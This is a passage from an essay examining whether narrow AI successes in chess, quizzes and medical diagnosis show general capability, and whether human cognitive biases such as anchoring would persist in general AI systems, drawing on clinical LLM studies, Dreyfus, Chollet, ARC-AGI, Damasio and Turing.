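The model's lead was largest when there was least information. But the two doctors worked only from the same written records as the model, and could not see, question or examine the patients (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the study). They were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors.

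Another of the study's experiments compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with 553 doctors and other practitioners at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than the model's, though the comparison is not exact, because the human variation was between different people and the model's was between 100 answers from one system. Unlike Goldberg's formulas, the model still gave a range of answers, so it had some noise, though less than the practitioners.

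On a set of teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed. It typically listed 92% of them.

### Trials with patients

In earlier studies with actors playing the patients, AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, reasoned about diagnoses as well as primary care doctors or better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a Boston clinic. One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched in case of danger. The doctor never had to stop a conversation, but did once have to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

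Eight weeks later, three doctors used the medical records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included that diagnosis 90% of the time and ranked it first 56% of the time. Other doctors compared AMIE's suggestions with the clinic staff's without knowing which were which. They found the diagnoses about equally good, but rated the clinic's treatment plans as more practical and better value for money.

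In this study AMIE had only the chat, while the clinic's doctors could examine the patient and read the medical records. The doctors also received AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the opinion of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for those with a confirming test. Its accuracy was still high for the second group, so any influence of its list on the doctors probably explains only a small part of its success.

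Giving doctors access to a good model doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. On six older test cases that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reused, GPT-4 had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely above the 74% scored by doctors who could not. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. The model reduced the time per case but did not make diagnoses more accurate.

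Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions with a model's help, and nobody warned them that some of its answers were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the false answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians, in turn, influence models towards bad advice as well as good.

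### Do the models anchor too?

A model with high scores may still have the biases that affect doctors. Researchers test for these biases by changing a detail of a case that should not affect the answer, then checking whether it does.

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, *NEJM AI*, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases. One was the framing effect, in which the wording of a fact changes a decision. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when given survival rates, but only 12% of the time when given the equivalent death rates. The order of the facts also mattered. The models always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possibility if the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time if it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. Most of the biases were larger than earlier studies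 had found in doctors.

The models avoided one of the human biases. They correctly allowed for false positives when interpreting a test for a virus, which is the kind of reasoning that people get wrong in the problem about the Blue and Green cabs.

BiasMedQA, another test from 2024, takes 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and adds a sentence that might mislead a doctor, such as a mention of a recent patient with a similar complaint. This made several models less accurate, with GPT-4 affected least and some weaker models much more. *HIVMedQA* (2025) used a similar method with questions about HIV. Several models scored lower when the wording pointed towards a recent case, a common condition or the current treatment, although almost none showed detectable bias against demographic groups.

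More recent studies look for anchoring while a model works through a case. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives examples from three models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from a patient's medication that the patient's immune system was weak, but assumed HIV was the cause. It then focused on a cancer associated with HIV and missed the more likely explanation, that an earlier lymphoma had returned.

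Nori and colleagues noticed the same thing in o3. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 stuck with antibiotic poisoning as the explanation, ordered expensive scans and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, listed early on the possibility that the patient had swallowed something in the hospital, included a question about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

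o3 still seems to anchor on its first impression, and the panel compensates by forcing it to consider alternatives. Search might do the same for a chess program biased toward familiar moves, and hospitals try to do it for doctors with second opinions and checklists. However, Nori and colleagues found this pattern by reading selected cases, and did not measure how often o3 anchored with and without the panel.

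It is unclear whether newer models are less biased. GPT-4's strong result on BiasMedQA suggests that bias shrinks as models improve, but GPT-4 was also one of the two models in which Wang and Redelmeier found such large effects. The later studies used different cases and different ways of identifying bias, so they cannot show a trend. They do show that anchoring persisted in models tested in 2026.

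*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) argues that language models' errors often resemble doctors' biases but have different causes, since the models have no human psychology. But a model that changes its advice on surgery because of the wording still shows the framing effect, whatever the cause.

### From a prepared case to a patient

A prepared case leaves out much of the work of diagnosis, because someone has already decided which facts to collect and write down. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of this on 15 models, using 468 cases. When the models had to question a simulated patient instead of reading the whole case, their accuracy fell by 12.75%. The study links the drop to inefficient questioning and premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early.

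Records of real patients contain other people's thinking as well. In the Boston emergency study, the information from the first assessment included the nurse's notes and a provisional diagnosis, and the later records included the doctors' own reasoning. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes an AI tool at a Nairobi clinic that checks notes medical workers have already taken. Written notes also leave out things that a doctor in the room would notice, such as how distressed the patient sounds.

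Most people who see a doctor do not have a rare disease, and many have nothing seriously wrong. Microsoft's cases included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in healthy people. The emergency study included only patients whom the hospital later admitted. When most people tested are healthy, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses. Mammography correctly clears 98.5% of healthy women, yet about 15 in every 1,000 women screened get a false alarm, more than twice the number whose cancer it finds.

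Diagnosing an illness may not be the hardest part of a doctor's work either. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital system, said that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not necessarily reflect real clinical medicine, where outcomes are subtler and more varied. Adam Rodman, who worked on both Boston studies, thought the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

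Sometimes a patient's record lists the wrong problem. Two people had to leave the AMIE study because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason given for their appointment. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health, both of which the study excluded. A case prepared from their records would have been about the wrong problem. Both patients' real concerns came out while they were chatting with AMIE, so a machine can also do some of the work of finding the right problem.

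## Whether success at separate tasks is evidence of general capability

Deep Blue, Watson and MYCIN each did one job well, but none could have done another's. The extension premise therefore requires an inference from many systems that each do one job well to a single system that can do all those jobs.

### From many systems to one

Even if for every task there is a system that does it well, it doesn't follow that one system does every task well, just as having a key for every lock in a building doesn't mean that one key opens them all. Logicians call the mistaken inference a quantifier shift.

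A defender can reply that a caretaker doesn't need a master key, only a ring with all the keys on it. Engineers could put every specialist program in one box and add a selector, a component that passes each task to the right program. Suppose each specialist is right 99% of the time at its own task and useless at any other, and the selector picks the right specialist 80% of the time. The whole system is then right

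0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 79%

of the time, which is much worse than any specialist at its own task. Perfecting the specialists would raise this only to 80%. To reach 95%, the selector would have to be right 96% of the time.

The system does worse on longer jobs. If a job has five stages, each of which needs the right specialist and the right answer, and nobody catches mistakes, the system completes only 0.792⁵ ≈ 31% of such jobs. It also fails on tasks for which nobody has built a specialist. If these make up a fifth of all tasks, the success rate on single tasks falls from 79% to about 63%. There will always be some such tasks, because general capability includes coping with unfamiliar situations.

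An 80% selector is plausible because most tasks don't come with a label that identifies the right program. The choice is easy when the input is a chess position or a chest X-ray. It is harder when a parent asks whether a child with an earache should fly to a chess tournament tomorrow. A diagnostic program could suggest what is wrong with the ear, but a chess program wouldn't help, even though the question mentions chess. The answer depends on how flying affects a sore ear, how much the tournament matters to the child, and whether there is a train.

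### What would choose the specialists and set the goals

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this kind of choosing could not be programmed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he discussed the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program. Its designers hoped to give it the problem of improving its own operation, so that it could plan how to attack a new type of problem. A planning program has to separate the facts and operations that matter from those that don't. If the programmer doesn't make that distinction by hand, another program has to make it, which needs a distinction of its own, and so on without end.

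Dreyfus added that what matters depends on goals, and that people often don't know their goals in advance. They feel vaguely dissatisfied and find out what they needed only when something relieves the feeling. A programmer therefore can't simply enter the goals as data at the start.

The regress is a real difficulty for a program made entirely of explicit rules. It is less clearly a problem for a selector that learns from examples what usually matters, as Watson learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence. People, whose brains are finite, also stop the regress somehow. But Dreyfus's argument does suggest that a good selector can't be just one more narrow program. To deal with the earache question, it would need to know something about ears, aeroplanes, tournaments and parents, so it would already have a good deal of general capability.

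Recent systems that combine several parts are useful, but most of their generality comes from a language model. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, one language model plays every doctor on a panel. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes chatbots in which the language model directs the work and talks to the user, and can call on Wolfram Alpha, a separate program, for calculations.

Success at the three tasks examined so far also does not show that a machine can choose its own goals, because people set the goal in each one. Deep Blue's developers, for example, built it to play chess.

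### The first-step fallacy

Researchers have often treated a narrow success as the beginning of something general. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's account of the first year of machine translation, when researchers solved many problems quickly and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary, without getting good translations.

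Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this kind of reasoning. Mitchell recounts that Dreyfus applied it to the belief that AI research had been moving along a continuum from its first programs towards real intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a moon landing. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, but it can't climb past the top of the tree, and nobody could predict that limit from the distance it has already climbed.

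In Mitchell's version, the fallacy is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 (an OpenAI language model from 2020). People had hailed each one as a step towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

Even if it is a fallacy to infer general capability from success at one task, a particular success may still have been a first step toward it. GPT-3 now looks like such a step, since today's general-purpose models grew out of the same approach, whereas Deep Blue does not, because faster searching of chess positions never led to anything that could hold a conversation. Both machines were impressive when they appeared, so impressiveness doesn't distinguish them. The important difference is whether a machine's method keeps working as the range of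 tasks grows.

Dreyfus thought that, with the methods of his time, digital computers could handle rote association, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and simple formal problems, such as elementary logic or noughts and crosses. He thought they could manage only a small part of complex formal problems, in which he included chess, and could not handle everyday activities with no definite rules, such as understanding ordinary language or guessing riddles. He argued that researchers had wrongly generalised from success in the two easy areas to the two hard ones.

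He had some reason to be impatient. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program that Simon had helped to write. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

### Papert's reply and Kurzweil's optimism

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a fierce reply to Dreyfus, the computer scientist Seymour Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus treated the technical difficulties programmers had reported with particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. Papert also objected to questions such as "can computers play chess, yes or no?", because some computers play chess to some degree and the useful question is how well. A program had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

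Papert's most important point was that even if the computers of the 1960s had failed because a task was beyond them, a machine with a million times the capacity might do better. Greater capacity did help in chess, where Deep Blue, a fairly traditional search program, won largely through speed.

This is a strong reply to the claim that machines could never do these things, but it supports the extension premise less strongly. A bigger machine may overcome the obstacle in chess without getting any closer to understanding a riddle.

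A more direct reason for optimism is Kurzweil's hope that engineers would gradually broaden narrow AI by refining and combining their methods. In the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he also expected programs to become more flexible and to develop several ways of approaching each problem, as people do. On this view, no single step has to be large. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), disagrees. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is a different kind of project from building narrow ones.

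Watson provides some evidence for both sides. IBM's engineers adapted it to a new set of factual questions in a few weeks, as Kurzweil would expect, but years of work did not turn it into a good adviser on cancer. AlphaZero is stronger evidence of general capability, since one learning method produced systems that mastered chess, Go and shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

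### Why hard tasks can be easy for machines

Moravec's paradox is a reason to distrust intuitions about which successes are big steps. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that making a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test at an adult level is comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is very hard. His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, was that the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving contain the results of a billion years of evolutionary experience, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. People are so good at the older skills that they don't notice how difficult those skills are.

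Chess seems to require great intelligence because people find it hard, and they may find it hard because their brains are poorly suited to it. If so, a machine's victory partly shows that people are easy to beat at chess. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar point about Go, which DeepMind's researchers had described as one of the most challenging domains. Charades is easy for people but was much harder for AI, because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

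Moravec's paradox describes what machines could do with the methods of a period, and is not a law. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the things that had proved hardest for machines, and language models now do it well. But machines reached grandmaster level at chess long before they could converse well, although people find conversation much easier.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

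Skill at a task such as chess is decent evidence of wider ability in a person but need not be in a machine, as the AI researcher François Chollet explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for learning other things. Chollet also notes that people's results on quite different mental tests tend to be correlated. A machine, however, may have acquired the skill in a way that would not work for anything else.

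Chollet says that developers can make a program skilled at a task without giving it general ability in two ways. One is to build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue. The intelligence is then largely the engineers', since they could have worked on another problem, while the program could only play chess. The other is to supply huge amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

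In the extreme case, a program could store a vast table of situations with a good move for each, and respond to any new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, it could become very good at any video game, but we would not expect it to play well if the rules changed.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a more intelligent system gains more skill from the same amount of built-in knowledge and experience, over a range of tasks that differ from those it has already encountered. A player who reaches master level after a thousand games and a program that reaches it after a billion have the same skill, but they acquired it with very different efficiency. He concludes that there is "no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X consists of learning many different tasks.

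One can distinguish skill from efficient learning without defining intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. General capability also includes skills that developers supply through extensive training or built-in knowledge. A system with ten thousand such skills would be very capable, even if it had acquired them inefficiently. Efficient learning becomes essential when a task is unfamiliar, because developers cannot supply a skill before knowing that it will be needed.

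Chollet and others have built tests on this idea. In the original version, from 2019, a person or program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, so this is one of the few tests in which the player isn't given the goal.

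The score depends on how many actions the program takes compared with a person. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a program needs 100, the program gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. People could solve all the games, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

An experiment from that time shows the difference between skill and learning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its testers knew, with the help of software that people had written around the model. On an unfamiliar game it scored 0%. The software contained what people had worked out about the first game, and none of that applied to the second.

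### How much one success should change anyone's mind

Narrow success could be evidence for the argument's conclusion, that general capability can exist without the flaws of human cognition, even if it doesn't prove it. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone gives this conclusion a probability of 30% before any machine has beaten a chess champion. They think such a machine would very probably come along if the conclusion is true (95%), and nearly as probably if it is false (90%), since a chess machine needs no general capability. After the machine wins, the probability of the conclusion is

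(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%.

The victory raised the probability by about one percentage point. The numbers are invented, but any two likelihoods that are close together give a small change.

There is a good case that success at separate tasks is only weak evidence of general capability. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a comment on a 2016 Go victory, argues that specialised machines will probably beat people at any well-defined task because they carry no abilities that the task doesn't require. A hoe digs up roots better than a hand, but it can't hold a spear. If that is right, people should expect machines to win at chess, Go and quizzes whether or not anyone can build a general machine.

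Failure would have been more informative. If machines had never managed to beat people at chess, the same person's probability would have fallen from 30% to

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.085 ≈ 18%.

The 1997 chess victory matters mainly because it removed an objection. Dreyfus had treated the poor play of chess programs as a sign of how little digital computers could do, and he could no longer do so after that match.

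Now suppose that a machine learns unfamiliar games without instructions, as well as people do. The same person might think this 60% likely if the conclusion is true and 20% likely if it is false. Starting again from 30%, the probability rises to

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%.

This one success is much stronger evidence of general capability than the chess victory, because a narrow machine would probably have failed. We can infer less from it about whether the machine has human flaws.

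Each further success at a task of the first kind adds little evidence. Ten victories that each provided as little evidence as the one in chess would raise a probability of 30% to about 42% if they were independent. They would not be independent, because a method's success at shogi is not very surprising once it has won at chess.

The choice of tasks also introduces a bias, because researchers prefer tasks on which they can measure success. Cancer treatment, where Watson struggled, has no answer key. The ARC Prize Foundation observed that the reasoning models of early 2026 worked best in areas where the model already had enough knowledge and its answers could be checked exactly. Chess, quizzes and diagnosis all have checkable answers, so success at them is poor evidence of how well a machine would do at choosing a career or settling a family quarrel.

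A well-chosen task can also lose value as evidence once developers know about it. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on its older grid puzzles, the model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many such puzzles. After such training, a high score shows less about how well the model handles new problems.

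### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence has so many dimensions that neither a brilliant performance nor a ridiculous mistake shows how intelligent a machine is overall. Such inferences depend on picturing progress towards general intelligence as a ladder, with narrow programs at the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top, and they think this picture is mistaken.

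They call human intelligence "familiar" because people are used to its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, which may be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another. Even within a single field, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that hardly any person would make.

Their example of a misleading success is the IQ test. Language models can score above the human average, but this does not mean they have human-level general intelligence. Even if skill at IQ puzzles goes with wider abilities in people, it need not do so in language models. Chollet makes a similar point about chess.

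Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers as an example of a misleading failure. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody sees the difference, and the classifier will label it as something absurd. Some critics concluded that these programs had never learned what the objects were. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

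By this reasoning, KataGo's losses to ring-shaped groups do not show that it is bad at Go. That seems right as a judgement of its overall strength, but it is less reassuring to anyone who relies on the program, because an opponent who knows about the weakness can trigger it in almost every game. In a list of errors, a weakness like this may look the same as a rare mistake.

How much one success shows about a machine's other abilities also depends on how closely its abilities are correlated, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise. That could vary between kinds of machine. Deep Blue could only play chess, but training a language model on more text may improve its history, grammar and medical knowledge at once. Success in one would then be some evidence of ability in the others. This evidence has limits, even for the newest models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the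 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted.

If machines have a strange intelligence, with a different pattern of weaknesses from people, a general machine could well lack some human flaws. The weak reading of the conclusion requires only that. For the same reason, the machine would probably have flaws of its own.

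### How general-purpose models actually arrived

Dreyfus turned out to be wrong on one major point. Language models now handle ordinary language well, and they run on digital computers, which he said could not handle it at all.

Dreyfus was closer to being right about the methods of his day, since nobody succeeded in writing out the rules of ordinary language and common sense. He had also quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that such problems might need a new type of computer, one that worked with patterns and vague similarities and whose individual components had no easily described function. This description fits neural networks fairly well, although they run on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later distinguished a school of early AI based on logic from one based on statistics and an idealised picture of the brain, and general-purpose models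 came from the second.

Papert was right that size would matter. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's history, language models improved for years mainly because developers used more data and computing power, while the basic design published in 2017 stayed the same. Starting in 2024, developers made another large gain by having models reason at length before answering. Without this reasoning, models of every size had done poorly on the 2019 puzzles, so size was not the whole explanation.

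Kurzweil was right that AI would become much less narrow, but the main route was different from the one he described. Developers trained one network on an enormous range of text, and it acquired many skills together. They did not build a general-purpose model by joining a chess program to a quiz program and a diagnostic program. This also removed much of the need for a selector to choose among programs, since the same network interprets the question and answers it. Some ideas from narrow systems carried over. For example, reasoning models learn best where their answers can be checked exactly, much as AlphaZero learned from who had won each game.

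Goertzel admitted in 2023 that language models could do things many experts had expected only from systems with overall human-level competence. He still called them "closed-scope", meaning that they could do a very wide but fixed range of tasks that people had already demonstrated on the internet. A person who could do everything demonstrated on the internet by 2023 might still be unable to cope with the world of 2073.

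The unfamiliar games are a reasonable test of this, because their designers avoided any resemblance to existing games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its earlier reasoning. The second setup let the model make better use of its own work but, unlike the software written for Opus 4.6, gave it no hints about the games. It is hard to call a system that can do this closed-scope. But the games are small and self-contained, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports ARC Prize's warning that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI has arrived.

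There is now good evidence that one system can have a wide range of capabilities, but it comes from general-purpose models, and the victories at chess and quizzes add little to it. How these models were built also affects how they can be checked for noise and bias. If engineers had combined specialist systems, they could have checked each one first and then worried mainly about the selector. A network that learns thousands of skills at once, largely from human writing, has no separate parts that anyone can check this way.

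## Whether human errors are the price of human abilities

The no-return premise is that human flaws do not return when a system becomes general. It would be false if general intelligence depended on those flaws. A chess program can do without emotions and rules of thumb because its task is narrow. A machine that has to cope with almost anything may need something like them, and may then make the mistakes that come with them.

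### Mitchell's argument against pure intelligence

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports a talk at the Santa Fe Institute in which Mitchell called it a fallacy to think that anyone can describe intelligence "purely", without considering the limits, biases, strategies and goals of some particular kind of agent. Her examples come from human learning, in which people are curious, watch where others are looking, and want to cooperate and imitate. Mitchell thinks it is too early to rule out that any generally intelligent system needs these traits to some degree, though an engineer might regard them as quirks of human design.

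Imitation is one ability that brings a flaw with it. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, with some pointless steps included. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, while the children mostly copied them. Copying without asking why is a mistake here, but it also lets a child learn to tie a shoelace without first understanding knots.

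In her own paper, Mitchell uses this view against Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, and imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Russell imagines a climate control system that restores the atmosphere by getting rid of people. Mitchell finds such machines implausible because they would be brilliant, and as fast and precise as a computer, yet have no common sense. A general machine without human flaws looks implausible for a similar reason, because it would combine selected parts of a human mind with the precision of a computer.

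However, Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, and she ends by listing this as an open question. The evidence that the human mind is tightly integrated comes from one general intelligence, which evolution built. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, so nobody could remove one function and keep the other, but an aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from its engines.

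### Damasio's patients

The best-known evidence that reasoning needs emotion comes from people with brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had lost tissue low in the front of his brain to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he felt very little and could no longer manage his life. He might spend a whole afternoon at work deciding how to sort some papers. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage.

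Another patient with similar damage drove to Damasio's laboratory over icy roads and steered calmly through a patch where other drivers panicked and braked. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each one, and stopped only when Damasio picked a date for him.

Damasio argues that feelings learned from past results mark some options as bad and others as promising, so a person doesn't have to think them all through. If he is right, emotion does for people part of what pruning does for a chess program, but without the guarantee that the discarded options are worse.

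He and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Players choose from four decks, two that pay $100 a card and two that pay $50. Because of occasional penalties, ten cards from a $100 deck lose $250 overall, while ten from a $50 deck gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, but patients like Elliot kept returning to the $100 ones. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players, unlike the patients, also began to sweat slightly before choosing from a $100 deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

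The main criticism is that the patients may have failed because they had trouble changing a learned preference, rather than because they lacked emotion. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to unlearn it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland had also asked players more detailed questions and found that healthy players usually know which decks are better by the time they start choosing them. If so, they may not need a bodily hunch.

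Emotion can also make decisions worse. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues, people had 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. The bet is worth $1.25 on average, so a player who wants the most money should always take it. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet about 84% of the time and ended up with more money than healthy people, who bet about 58% of the time because they became cautious after losing.

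These studies fit the idea that human abilities bring flaws with them. The caution that cost healthy players money in the coin game is probably useful in most of life. But a machine may be able to get such an ability in another way. AlphaZero's network directs its search towards promising moves, and the system does not panic. Chess makes this fairly easy, since the rules define winning. A general machine would have to judge how much an appointment or a friendship matters, and nobody has rules for that. Dietrich and colleagues observe that researchers have widely accepted motivation as part of intelligence since Damasio's book, but that the user or trainer supplies the motivation even in advanced deep learning systems.

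### Why no machine can be infallible

Mathematics gives a different kind of reason to expect flaws. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing, who had worked out the theory of computers before anyone built one, discussed an objection to intelligent machines. For some systems of logic, no machine can correctly decide for every formula whether it has a proof, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually decide.

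Turing replied that the comparison was unfair. Mathematicians make mistakes while trying out new methods, and people forgive them and let them try again. A machine that could also give an occasional wrong answer would not have to leave questions unanswered. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the theorems put no limit on how much intelligence a machine can show if it is allowed to make mistakes.

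This remark means only that, on certain problems, a machine must either give no answer or risk a wrong one. A machine that made one mistake in a billion answers would be fallible in Turing's sense but still far more reliable than any person.

In a result related to Turing's point, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

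The simplest version of the proof uses a short program that queries the system about whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, which makes the answer false. If the system gives any other answer or declines to answer, the program stops immediately. A system that is never wrong therefore cannot answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself can never give that answer.

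Panigrahy and Sharan obtain similar results for planning problems and for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. They also note that looser definitions might allow one system to have all three properties. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a related theorem by Kurt Gödel for a different purpose, to argue that machines can never match human minds. Their critics answer that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

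The result has little to do with human flaws, because the difficult problem was built around a particular system, and someone could build one like it for a person. Suppose a program asks Maria whether it will ever stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops if she doesn't. She can't truthfully say yes, although her brother can see that the program will stop if she doesn't. Every reasoner has questions like this that it can't answer correctly, but they don't explain why people misjudge the cost of a kitchen or forget their groceries.

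### The cost of thinking longer

In the 1950s Herbert Simon objected to theories in which people compare every option and choose the best, since nobody has the time or the information to do so. In one of his examples, a person selling a house cannot know every offer that will arrive, so a sensible owner sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The broader idea that people reason as well as their limits allow became known as bounded rationality. The owner will sometimes sell a week before a better offer would have come. That is a flaw if the standard is the highest possible price, but waiting forever would be worse.

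At the Santa Fe workshop, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that intelligent agents choose among many such rules of thumb. He thinks it often makes sense to use one automatically, watch for signs that it is failing, and switch if it does. Millhouse and colleagues also report a talk by the psychologist Alison Gopnik about the choice between exploring and using what one already knows. Always trying new restaurants leads to more bad dinners, but someone who always returns to a favourite may never find a better one. No agent with a limited number of choices can avoid both kinds of loss. Gopnik argues that people handle this partly by growing up slowly, with a long childhood for exploring and an adulthood for using what they found.

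Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned Simon's idea into a method they call resource-rational analysis. They work out which way of thinking would give the best results, given the time and effort it takes, and then check whether people think that way. Their best-known case is anchoring. In their model, a person starts from an initial guess and improves it in small steps. Each step removes part of the remaining error but takes time, and eventually the improvement is too small to justify another step.

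Suppose a guess about a historical date starts 16 years off, and each step halves the error that remains. Let each year of error cost 1 point and each step 1.5 points. After k steps the total cost is

16 / 2ᵏ + 1.5 × k.

This comes to 7 points after two steps, 6.5 after three and 7 after four. The best policy is to stop after three steps, when the guess is still two years too close to the anchor. An observer who ignored the time penalty would call those two years a bias. If the penalty were only 0.01 points per step, the best policy would be to take ten steps, which leaves an error of about six days.

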